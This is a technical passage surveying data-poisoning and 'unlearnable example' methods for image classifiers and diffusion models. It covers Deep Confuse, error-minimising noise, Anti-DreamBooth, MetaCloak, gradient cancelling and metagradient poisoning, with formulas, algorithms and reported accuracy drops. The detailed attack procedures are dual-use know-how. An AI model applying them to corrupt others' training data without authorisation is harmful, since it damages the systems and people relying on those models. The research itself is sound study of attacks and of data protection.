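Feng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class subset of ImageNet with 2,600 training photographs of jellyfish and bulbuls, a kind of songbird. The victim classifiers had the same architecture as the imaginary classifier, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 500 hidden units for MNIST, and five convolutional layers for the other datasets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over ten runs.

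| Dataset | Bound (0 to 255 scale) | Trained on clean images | Trained on perturbed images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 99.32% ± 0.05 | 0.25% ± 0.04 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.28% ± 0.17 | 28.77% ± 2.80 | 10% |
| Two-class ImageNet | 25.5 | 88.5% ± 2.32 | 54.2% ± 11.19 | 50% |

Only the CIFAR-10 test used the usual bound of 8. On MNIST, the noise can turn a black background pixel dark grey, which may be noticeable. Average accuracy on ImageNet was no better than guessing, but accuracy varied widely between runs. The ImageNet test set has only 100 images, and the code page includes a warning to repeat this experiment with several random seeds.

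Yuan and Wu (2021) reran the attack in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* and found much weaker effects. They used essentially the same bounds and again gave the victim the surrogate's architecture, but over five runs accuracy fell only to 46.21% on MNIST, 44.84% on CIFAR-10 and 93.00% on the two ImageNet classes. They attribute convergence problems to the method's use of two competing networks. Their victims also had a different architecture from the original ones, minimised squared error instead of cross-entropy and stopped training early, any of which could have weakened the attack. Yuan and Wu were promoting a rival method, although they say they followed the original procedure for training the surrogates.

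The CIFAR-10 effect has held up better than the other two. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained a pretrained ResNet50 on Deep Confuse's version of the dataset. It reached only 40.21% accuracy, compared with 55.32% with Yuan and Wu's perturbations.

### Accuracy far below chance

On MNIST, 0.25% accuracy means about 25 correct answers on the 10,000 test digits, while random guessing would give about 1,000. A network that had learned nothing about digits could not be wrong so reliably. The poisoned network must detect some feature of a clean 3 and treat it as evidence against the label "3".

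Feng and colleagues found signs of this in a simpler model. They trained linear support vector machines on clean and perturbed digits and displayed the weights as images. The weights learned from clean digits looked like templates of the digits, while those learned from perturbed digits had largely the opposite sign. The model trained on perturbed digits also relied heavily on the corners of the image, where digits have no strokes.

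Suppose, as a made-up example, that on a perturbed 3 the noise adds 10 to the score for "3" and the strokes subtract 4. The total is 6, so the network gives the correct label and its training loss is low. A clean 3 has no noise, so its score for "3" is −4, and almost any other label scores higher.

A data owner should not always want accuracy below chance. On a two-class problem, anyone who noticed that a network had 0% accuracy could swap its output labels and get a perfect classifier. With ten classes, near-zero accuracy reveals less about the correct label, because the network may scatter its answers over the nine wrong ones.

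### Choosing which mistakes the victim makes

Deep Confuse can also steer each class towards a particular wrong label. The attacker picks a rule η that turns every label into a different one, and solves

$$\min_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),\, \eta(y)\big)$$

with the same inner problem as before. The training labels stay correct, and η appears only in the attacker's loss. In the algorithm, the attacker replaces *y* with η(*y*) in the generator's update and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

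Feng and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a rule that adds one to each digit, so that a 1 should come out as a 2 and a 9 as a 0. The victim gave the planned label to 79.7% of the clean test digits, the correct label to 1.48%, and other wrong labels to the rest. This attack redirects whole classes, whereas the targeted attacks in the previous sections redirect a single image. A user who worked out the rule could subtract one from every answer and be right about 80% of the time, so the data keeps much of its value.

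The label-specific loss has a practical advantage as well. It can't fall below zero, whereas the ordinary version of Deep Confuse maximises cross-entropy, which can rise without limit even when the victim makes no further mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that this lack of a ceiling leads to exploding gradients and gives the attacker no clear point at which to stop. For their own generator they maximise

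$$L_{\text{sur}} = \log \min_{k \neq y} p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *k*. With ten classes, this has a maximum of −log 9, or about −2.2, which it reaches when the correct label has probability zero and the nine wrong ones share the rest equally. This loss therefore favours scattered mistakes over a consistent swap that a user could undo.

### Smaller bounds and partly clean datasets

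Feng and colleagues varied the noise bound on MNIST from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracy dropped suddenly once the bound passed 0.15, or about 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. They speculate that the drop is related to another group's theoretical guarantee for networks at a bound of 0.1. But that guarantee concerns noise in test images, and they did not check the connection.

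The attack also depends on perturbing most of the dataset. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that, in the paper's MNIST results, the victim classifier performed well when less than 60% of the training images were perturbed, even at a bound of 0.3. Feng and colleagues replied that perturbing 60% or more is realistic for an owner who does so before releasing a dataset. That is fair for a single release, but it doesn't help the owner if the user can collect similar images elsewhere.

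A victim trained on a mix of clean and perturbed images may reach high accuracy by learning only from the clean ones. To check whether the perturbed images helped, its accuracy should be compared with that of a network trained on the clean images alone. Fowl and colleagues made this comparison for their own attack, which perturbs images using a fixed classifier. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean, the clean images alone gave 82.30% accuracy, and adding the perturbed 90% raised it only to 85.34%. With half the images clean, adding the perturbed half made no real difference (92.48% without it and 92.20% with it). The perturbations had made those images nearly useless for training, but the victim could still learn the task from the clean ones.

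The same comparison matters for newer methods. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that its perturbations lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.12% to 28.12% when applied to the whole training set, and caused a noticeable drop at every mixture of clean and perturbed images. However, the 95.12% comes from training on all 50,000 clean images, and removing the perturbed images from a mixture would also leave accuracy somewhat below that.

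## Updating the noise and the surrogate in turn without a gradient through training

Deep Confuse's two networks do not converge if they are simply updated in turn, but alternating updates do work when both lower the same loss. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (a different group from the MetaPoison researchers) used noise that makes every training image easier to classify, which they called error-minimising noise.

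With cross-entropy loss, the gradient that raises the score of an image's correct class has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network already gives to that class. The gradient at *p* = 0.99 is therefore a fiftieth of the gradient at *p* = 0.5. If the noise brings the loss on every image close to zero, these gradients are small and training changes the network little.

### Error-minimising noise

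The data owner starts with an untrained surrogate, a ResNet-18 in the main experiments, and repeats these steps:

1. They train the surrogate on perturbed images for a few steps (ten on CIFAR-10).
2. They freeze the surrogate and go through the whole training set, adjusting the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss for the correct label.
3. They measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images, and stop once it falls below 1%.

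The noise update for image *i* is

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big[\,\delta_i - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i} L_i(\theta, \delta_i)\big)\big]$$

where η is the step size and Π cuts the noise back to the bound. This is projected gradient descent, a standard way to make evasion attacks, but with the sign reversed so that the loss falls. The owner takes 20 such steps per image in each round, with η set to a tenth of ε. With a bound of 8, each step moves a pixel value by 0.8, so ten steps in the same direction reach the bound.

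Huang, Ma and colleagues also made a version with one noise pattern per class. They adjusted the shared pattern by one step for each image in the class, and the adjustments accumulated. They computed these patterns from 20% of the training images and then added them to all the training images. Per-class noise is easier to make but also easier to discover, because the same pattern appears on thousands of images.

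On CIFAR-10, making per-image noise took about 60% as long as an ordinary 60-epoch training run, and making per-class noise took about 10% as long. Each pass of per-image noise updates needs 20 gradient computations per image, roughly as much computation as 20 epochs of training. If the 60% estimate is right, the noise and the surrogate can be updated in turn for only a few rounds, so the surrogate trains for a few dozen steps at most.

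The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 victims on clean test images, before and after the owner perturbed the whole training set. The perturbation bound was 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and 16 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Per-image noise | Per-class noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% | 1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% | 1% |

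The clean ImageNet figures differ because the per-image experiment used only a fifth of the training images.

Random noise with one pattern per class also stopped the network from learning, but only from about the fifteenth epoch, so a victim could avoid most of the damage by ending training early. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training. Noise made separately for each image to raise its loss did little harm in these tests, and Huang, Ma and colleagues concluded that only error-minimising noise works when made for each image separately.

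*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a method by Fowl and colleagues that keeps a pretrained surrogate fixed, instead of updating it in turn with the noise, and perturbs each image towards a chosen wrong label. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) found that this method reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.51%, compared with 13.20% for error-minimising noise. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 13.75% against 1.60%. Alternation may explain some of the difference, but the two methods also optimise the noise towards different labels.

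Like other unlearnable examples, these images do not spoil a dataset that also contains clean ones. When Huang, Ma and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10, the victim model reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. But when they perturbed every image of one class, birds, the model misclassified most clean birds and classified the other classes about as well as before.

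This matters for people who want to keep their faces out of a recognition system. In a test with photographs of 10,575 people, the researchers perturbed those of 50 people, using only photographs of 100 strangers to prepare the noise. The trained network recognised the 50 in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. However, it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people.

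### One objective under two names

Huang, Ma and colleagues describe their method as bilevel optimisation, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) still does. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; L_i(\theta, \delta_i)$$

where *n* is the number of images. One minimisation sits inside the other, but both minimise the same training loss, so together they are a single minimisation over θ and δ. Adjusting one group of variables while holding the other fixed is coordinate descent, an ordinary method for problems with one level. In a real bilevel attack, the trained network's loss on clean images would be the outer objective. Yu and colleagues separate the two objectives clearly, although they call both of them bilevel.

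Because the two levels agree, leaving out the gradient through training costs nothing as far as this objective goes. Suppose the owner did train the surrogate to a minimum for each choice of noise. The chain rule would give

$$\frac{d}{d\delta} L\big(\hat\theta(\delta), \delta\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} + \left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient of L with respect to the weights is zero at a minimum, so the second term disappears, and with it the derivative that makes bilevel problems so computationally demanding. Only the direct gradient with respect to the pixels remains, and it takes one backward pass to compute. The alternating updates also don't cycle here, because both sides minimise the same objective. Apart from the randomness of minibatches, a sufficiently small step on either the noise or the surrogate's weights lowers the same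 loss.

The drawback is that the objective no longer has a term for clean images. A network can reach almost zero training loss on CIFAR-10 without any noise, just by learning the images. That solution minimises the objective as well as any other and leaves the data fully usable.

A toy example with two numbers shows how the order of the updates determines the result. Let *w* be what the surrogate has learned from the pictures and δ what the noise contributes, with a loss of (1 − *w* − δ)². Every pair that adds up to 1 is a minimum. If the owner fully trains the surrogate before updating the noise, *w* becomes 1, the gradient for the noise is zero, and δ stays at 0. If the owner stops training at *w* = 0.2 and then minimises the loss over the noise, δ becomes 0.8. A victim model that starts at *w* = 0 and trains on the perturbed data then learns only *w* = 0.2, so its output on a clean picture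 is 0.2 instead of 1.

In a real network the noise acts through the weights, so the two contributions do not separate this neatly. But the example fits the advice of Huang, Ma and colleagues to give the surrogate far fewer steps than in normal training. Harm to the victim, which is not part of the objective, comes from this schedule, from perturbing every image, and from the tendency of networks to learn the noise instead of the pictures, which a later section examines.

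The owner therefore cannot tell from the training loss how well the noise will protect the data, and has to train a test victim on the noised data to find out. The owner also cannot use the method to choose which mistakes the victim makes, unlike an attacker using MetaPoison or Deep Confuse.

Other researchers have returned to objectives that specify the intended damage. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) trains a noise generator against a classifier, evaluates the classifier on clean validation images, and computes gradients through its training by implicit differentiation. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) argues that the inner and outer objectives conflict in the usual two-level formulation. Its method first picks the weights of a network that performs badly, then adjusts the perturbations so that training on the perturbed data ends close to those weights.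 This criticism applies more to attacks that raise the clean loss than to error-minimising noise, where the two objectives coincide.

### Training the surrogate adversarially

Error-minimising noise has little effect on a victim who uses adversarial training, in which each training step first perturbs the images to raise the network's loss on them. Fu and colleagues saw that this perturbation pushes the loss back up, which undoes the work of the noise. They therefore chose noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such perturbation:

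$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t} \; \max_{|a_i| \le \rho} \; L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i + \delta_i) + a_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the adversarial perturbation, ρ is its bound, and *t* is a random crop, flip or similar change to the image. The result is called robust error-minimising noise.

At each iteration, the owner takes a minibatch and initialises new noise for it, but continues training the same surrogate. For each noise step, they draw several random transformations, find an adversarial perturbation for each transformed image, and average the gradients of the loss with respect to the noise, treating the perturbations as constants. After the noise steps, they train the surrogate for one step on images that carry both the noise and a new adversarial perturbation. After the last iteration, the owner computes the final noise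 for every image against the trained surrogate.

The noise bound ε has to be larger than ρ. If ρ were equal to ε or larger, the adversarial perturbation could simply subtract the noise, and the worst-case loss could never fall below the loss on the clean image. (The transformations complicate this slightly, but the principle is the same.)

Fu and colleagues perturbed all of CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and adversarially trained ResNet-18 victims with a bound of 4. Ordinary error-minimising noise gave almost no protection, lowering accuracy only from 89.51% on clean data to 88.62%. Robust noise made with ρ = 4 lowered it to 48.16%. Against victims that were not adversarially trained, robust noise was less effective than ordinary noise, leaving accuracy at 27.09% compared with 13.20%.

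Robust noise needed the random transformations to work against adversarial training. Without them, an adversarially trained victim still reached 89.41% accuracy, almost the same as with clean data, although a normally trained victim reached only 18.55%.

The owner uses adversarial perturbations twice in the algorithm, when computing the noise and when training the surrogate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the two uses separately in *Stable Unlearnable Example*. The victims again trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 4.

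| Surrogate's training | Perturbation while computing the noise | Time | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 22 hours | 46.72% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 15 hours | 88.28% |
| Adversarial | None | 6 hours | 37.90% |
| Adversarial | Random | 6 hours | 30.26% |

All the protection came from the adversarially trained surrogate. Searching for the worst perturbation at each noise step took most of the time and made the noise less effective. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that the noise overfits to perturbations that are too similar, and their method, in the last row, uses random ones instead. So in this family of methods, the owner gains more from a surrogate that resembles the victim than from solving the noise problem more exactly.

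### Protecting photographs from image generators

Researchers have applied the same alternation to models that generate images. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the text appears. DreamBooth fine-tunes such a model on a few photographs of one person so that it can depict them in new scenes. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) perturbs people's photographs before publication so that a model fine-tuned on them will produce poor pictures.

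Their stated goal is a real bilevel problem: choose noise so that the fine-tuned model has a high reconstruction loss on the person's clean photographs. To approximate it, they tried a surrogate that they had fine-tuned once on clean photographs and then froze, and a method called alternating surrogate and perturbation learning. In each round of the alternation, the owner does the following:

1. They copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on clean reference photographs.
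2. They adjust the noise to raise the copy's loss on the perturbed photographs, then discard the copy.
3. They fine-tune the surrogate itself on the updated photographs.

The noise here raises the loss, whereas error-minimising noise lowers it, so the noise and surrogate updates now push the loss in opposite directions. The owner again avoids differentiating through training, which is possible because they measure the loss on the perturbed photographs, whose pixels affect it directly, although the stated goal requires measuring it on the clean ones.

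Le and colleagues ran their tests on 50 people from each of two face datasets, protecting four photographs of each person. The table shows the share of generated pictures in which a face detector found no face, for the text prompt used in fine-tuning and for a new prompt.

| Dataset and prompt | No protection | Frozen surrogate | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, same prompt | 7% | 56% | 63% |
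| VGGFace2, new prompt | 21% | 62% | 76% |
| CelebA-HQ, same prompt | 10% | 34% | 31% |
| CelebA-HQ, new prompt | 26% | 35% | 34% |

Alternation helped on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA-HQ, where the frozen surrogate did slightly better. It also took five minutes per person, compared with two for the frozen surrogate. The paper nevertheless concludes that alternation is better because it imitates DreamBooth's training more closely, and uses only alternation in all later tests. In a study with 40 participants, the protection reduced the average number of good-quality pictures out of six from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. But the protection needed most of the photographs to be perturbed. When three of the four photographs were clean, the detector missed a face in only 8% of pictures.

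Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, object to the fine-tuning on clean photographs in this alternation, because a person who trains only on perturbed ones never goes through that stage. In *Anti-DreamBooth* the clean fine-tuning changes only the temporary copy, but the owner computes the noise against that copy, so the mismatch still affects the noise. They also argue that noise made with a single surrogate overfits to one course of training, a problem *MetaPoison* also addresses, and that simple image processing removes the noise.

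MetaCloak therefore keeps five surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning. At each of 4,000 steps, the owner picks one at random, trains a copy on the perturbed photographs for one look-ahead step, and adjusts the noise to raise the copy's loss. They apply random transformations such as blurring and cropping throughout, and then train the chosen surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs. Making the noise for one person takes about three GPU-hours.

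MetaCloak resembles MetaPoison, but it uses a first-order approximation that treats the weights after the look-ahead as constants. The look-ahead therefore only moves the surrogate to a slightly later point in training before the owner computes an ordinary gradient. The owner uses one surrogate at a time, so any averaging of gradients over the pool happens across successive steps rather than within a step.

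An ablation on VGGFace2 measures the effects of the pool and the transformations separately, in a setting where people blur, flip and crop the photographs before fine-tuning. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Method | Face-detection score | Identity-match score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alternation | 0.879 | 0.193 |
| With the surrogate pool | 0.787 | 0.056 |
| With random transformations | 0.515 | 0.072 |
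| With both (MetaCloak) | 0.432 | −0.151 |

The transformations accounted for most of the effect in hiding the face altogether, while the surrogate pool and the transformations contributed about equally to making the face look like someone else's. So the evidence supports using several surrogates, but much of MetaCloak's advantage in this setting comes from preparing the noise for image processing, which plain alternation did not do.

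The advantage is less consistent when nobody processes the photographs. On VGGFace2, plain alternation had the better identity-match score (−0.342 against −0.051) and also did better on picture quality. *MetaCloak* reports that its method does better on this identity measure, which is true on CelebA-HQ (−0.654 against −0.238) but not on VGGFace2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool either, because MetaCloak's noise also had to work under transformations, which may have weakened it when there were none.

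### Whether the surrogate should start afresh

In all these alternations, the surrogate starts each round with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. The victim trains only on the final perturbed images. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares carrying over the inner weights, which it calls a warm start, with resetting them to their initial values before every outer update, which it calls a cold start.

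Both methods reach the same weights if the training loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, and if the inner training converges each time. But a network with more weights than it needs can fit a dataset in many ways, and a warm-started network moves to a solution near its old weights. As the data change, it can end up with weights that fit both the earlier versions and the current one. Its behaviour then depends on the whole sequence of datasets, but the victim receives only the last one.

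Vicol and colleagues showed this with dataset distillation, which makes a few synthetic examples so that a model trained on them does well on a large real dataset. With ten synthetic examples for MNIST, a linear classifier reached 97.5% accuracy with a warm start and 89.1% with a cold start. But when they trained a new classifier from scratch on the final warm-started examples, it reached only 17.1%. For CIFAR-10, the three accuracies were 59.8%, 46.9% and 8.9%, the last of which is below chance.

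For someone who publishes perturbed data, only the retraining figure matters. An attacker who judged warm-started poisons by the surrogate trained alongside them could badly overestimate their effect, which is a good reason to test on freshly trained victim models.

Error-minimising noise passes that test even though its surrogate has a warm start. The victims in the first table all trained from new random weights and still learned little that worked on clean images. The difference is probably due to the task. Ten synthetic examples constrain a classifier very little, so its accuracy can depend heavily on its earlier training, whereas every new network learns much the same thing from 50,000 images with noise tied to their labels. The surrogate's earlier training is also short, if it lasts only a few dozen steps. The surrogate for robust error-minimising noise trains for much longer, but recomputing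 all the noise at the end at least keeps noise from earlier rounds out of the final images.

Anti-DreamBooth faces a milder version of the problem because its surrogate and the model it is meant to disrupt both start from a pretrained generator. If the owner of the photographs guesses the right generator, they know the victim's starting weights. They still can't reproduce the victim's training sequence, because their surrogate fine-tunes on photographs that keep changing, while the victim fine-tunes on the final versions from the beginning.

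Restarting the surrogate often, as Deep Confuse does, makes the noise work on many training histories instead of one, but there is little direct evidence that this helps poisoning. The gain from re-initialisation in MetaPoison could be due to chance, and Souri and colleagues compared their retrained surrogate with a fixed one, not with one that kept training without a restart.

*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) points out that the theory of Vicol and colleagues does not cover restarts that stop after a fixed number of steps. Attackers who restart deep surrogates use this kind of restart, because training each surrogate to a minimum would take too long.

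## Differentiating through the whole training run to lower overall accuracy

Error-minimising noise avoids differentiating through training, but the owner has to perturb nearly every image. An attacker who controls only a few per cent of the images and wants to lower accuracy on all test images can't use this method. This is the hardest of the three goals, and MetaPoison's two-step look-ahead made little progress on it. More successful attacks account for the final trained model, not just the next few training steps.

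### Why a few poisons do so little harm

A model with one weight shows how strongly clean images counteract the poison. Suppose training pulls the weight equally towards each of 99 clean points at 0 and one poison at *z*. The weight settles at the average, *z*/100. If the poison must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can move the weight by at most 0.01. This limits a targeted attack less, because only a few clean images closely resemble the target, whereas an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change predictions that thousands of clean images support.

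The attacker also doesn't know the test images, so they measure the damage on clean images of their own and hope it carries over to the test set. Adjusting 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels means choosing about three million numbers, so the attacker can easily overfit to their own clean images.

Lowering overall accuracy is harder than early results suggested. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) reran two older attacks on MNIST with the number of poisons fixed at 3% of the clean data, and found that the attacks did less damage as the training set grew. On the full dataset, the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points and took 2,153 hours.

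Wrong labels alone don't lower accuracy much either. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 0.07 points.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues proposed an attack called total gradient descent ascent. A generator network takes an image and its label and returns an altered image, which the attacker adds to the clean data with the label unchanged. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce its input, so that the poisons start out looking like ordinary images. The attack sets no fixed bound on how much the generator can change an image.

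The attacker then alternates between the generator and a surrogate that has already trained on clean data. The surrogate takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned images. The generator takes one step that raises the surrogate's loss on held-out clean images, in the direction

$$-\,(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}})^{\top} H^{-1} M_\xi$$

where *L*_val is the held-out loss and *M*_ξ is the mixed derivative of the training loss with respect to the surrogate's weights and the generator's weights ξ. This is the implicit-differentiation formula from earlier. Lu and colleagues use conjugate gradient, an iterative method for linear systems, to avoid forming the Hessian. The surrogate is not at a minimum after 20 steps, so the direction is only approximate.

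Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%. The attack took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

The attacker must measure the damage on clean images. A simpler version of the attack instead raises the loss on the whole poisoned training set, which doesn't require a gradient through training. But poisons that are hard to classify raise that loss by themselves, even if the network still classifies clean images well. On MNIST, the convolutional network's accuracy rose slightly under this version, from 99.13% to 99.55%.

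Lu and colleagues also tested resetting the surrogate to its clean weights in each round. This reduced the accuracy drop on the same network from 1.11 to 0.80 points. However, under the update rule as written in the paper, the reset surrogate is never more than one gradient step from its clean weights, so it had little chance to learn from the poisons. The test is therefore weak evidence about surrogates that restart and then train fully.

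### Gradient cancelling

In 2023, Lu and colleagues reversed the order of the problem by using gradient cancelling, an attack that starts from a chosen set of bad weights.

To get the bad weights, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data and changes its weights directly to raise the loss, up to a limit on the size of the change. This lowers accuracy far more than poisoning does, even when the weights change less. On MNIST, poisoning with total gradient descent ascent changed the convolutional network's weights by 74% of their size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while a direct change of 50% lowered it by 24.78 points.

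The attacker then adjusts the poisons to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert\, g_{\text{clean}}(\theta_p) + r\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta_p) \,\big\rVert^2$$

Here θ_p is the bad weights, the two *g*'s are the average training gradients on clean images and on poisons, and *r* is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images. If the sum is zero, the overall training gradient doesn't move a network away from θ_p once it gets there. The attacker keeps the weights fixed at θ_p while optimising the poisons, and so doesn't have to simulate training.

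In the one-weight example, suppose the attacker wants the weight to settle at 1. The 99 clean points contribute a gradient of 99 and the poison contributes 1 − *z*, so *z* must be 100 for the gradients to cancel. With 99 poisons instead of one, each would only need to be at 2. In a small linear regression, Lu and colleagues also found that the poisons lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

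A network trained from random weights may not reach θ_p, even if the gradient there is zero. Lu and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on the poisoned data. The table uses figures from both of their papers to compare the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Attack | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.16 |
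| MetaPoison, adapted to this goal | 2.05 |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 5.54 |
| Gradient matching, adapted to this goal | 6.01 |
| Gradient cancelling | 13.73 |

The bad weights themselves lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 21.69 points. Lu and colleagues estimated that reaching them would take about 129% as many poisons as clean images. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data still produced nearly two-thirds of that drop, and increasing them to 100% raised it only to 18.33 points.

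The attacker also gains by choosing target weights that make the model less confident. For logistic regression on MNIST, halving all the target weights leaves every prediction the same but makes the weights easier to reach. This change increased the accuracy drop from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points at the same 3% poisoning rate.

### The exact gradient, step by step

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (March 2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compute the metagradient through every step of a complete training run and use it to update the poisons.

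Let *s*ₜ be the state of training at step *t*, meaning the weights and anything else the training algorithm carries forward, such as momentum. Each step applies a known rule, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ(*s*ₜ, δ), where δ stands for the poisons. Let λₜ be the gradient of the adversarial loss *A* with respect to the state at step *t*. The chain rule gives

$$\lambda_T = \nabla A(s_T), \qquad \lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_\delta A = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}$$

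This is the backward form of unrolling described earlier, written for any step-by-step training algorithm.

The earlier example with two weights shows that this agrees with the forward calculation. For *w*₁, each training step multiplies any earlier change in the weight by 0.8 and adds 0.1 times the change in the poison. To find d*w*₁/d*z* after three steps, we start with λ₃ = 1, which gives λ₂ = 0.8 and λ₁ = 0.64. Multiplying each of these by 0.1 gives contributions of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.064, which add up to 0.244. The forward calculation starts from the two-step value of 0.18 and gives the same answer, 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.244.

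Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few training states and recreates the others exactly by training forwards again from the nearest stored one. The repeated steps must be identical to the original ones, so Engstrom and colleagues fix the order of the images, the augmentation and every other source of randomness within a run.

REPLAY has a setting *k* that trades memory against computation. With 1,000 training steps and *k* = 10, it works as follows:

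1. Train once and store the state at every hundredth step, from 0 to 900.
2. Go back to step 900, train to the end again, and store every tenth state.
3. Go back to step 990, repeat the last ten steps, and store every state.
4. Carry λ back through those ten steps, delete their states, and do the same from step 980.
5. After working back to step 900, delete that segment's states and start on the one from 800 to 900.

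The computer holds at most ten states at each of three levels, so it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000. Each level computes the whole run once, so the three levels together take as many training steps as three runs. Differentiating each step requires computing it once more, which makes the total four runs. In general, for *T* steps and at most *k* states per level, REPLAY stores about *k* log*ₖ* *T* states and takes 1 + log*ₖ* *T* runs. With *k* = 2 instead of 10, it would store only about 20 states here but take 11 runs.

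A metagradient therefore takes several times as much computation as training the network once. The differentiated steps are also slower than ordinary training steps, because each requires backpropagating through a backward pass.

### Metasmoothness

An exact metagradient helps the attacker only if it remains accurate after a step. With standard training routines, a tiny change to the poisons can alter the metagradient completely. Engstrom and colleagues call a routine metasmooth if its metagradient changes gradually as the training data change.

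They measure this without computing any metagradients. They choose a random direction in which to change the training images and train three networks: one on the original images, one after a small move in that direction, and one after a second move of the same size. For each weight, they check whether the two moves changed it in the same direction. The score is

$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\, \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\, \mathrm{sign}(\Delta'_i)$$

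where Δᵢ and Δ′ᵢ are the changes in weight *i* after the first and second moves, and *d*ᵢ is the size of its total change. Suppose one weight goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6, and another goes from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0.1. The first weight agrees with itself and has a total change of 0.6. The second disagrees and has a total change of 0.1. The score is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1.

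Engstrom and colleagues compared how smooth many versions of a training routine were for ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10. Widening the layers and dividing the network's final scores by about ten both made the routine smoother. So did placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across each minibatch, before the layer's nonlinear function instead of after it.

For the poisoning attack, they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so a slight change in the weights can switch which value it keeps, whereas an average changes gradually.

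The smoothest training routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones but much easier to attack. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to raise the held-out loss, the smoothness score strongly predicted how far they could raise it.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

The attacker had the 40,000 training images, of which they could replace 1,000, and 10,000 held-out images on which to measure the damage. A separate 10,000 images formed the test set. The paper describes a 12-epoch training routine, but its table of settings lists 18 epochs.

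At each step, the attacker trains a new network on the current poisons, starting from random weights and with the data in a new random order. The attacker then uses REPLAY to compute the metagradient of the loss on a minibatch of held-out images, and moves every poison value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this loss. Training each network from scratch avoids the warm-start problem and means the poisons have to work across many random starts.

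This attack produced the drop from 92.4% to 78% described at the start. The poisoned network was less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which Engstrom and colleagues cite as reaching 83%. They also ran gradient cancelling under the same pixel limits, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Their own poisons still lowered accuracy considerably when the victim trained with an ordinary routine that lacked the smoothing changes.

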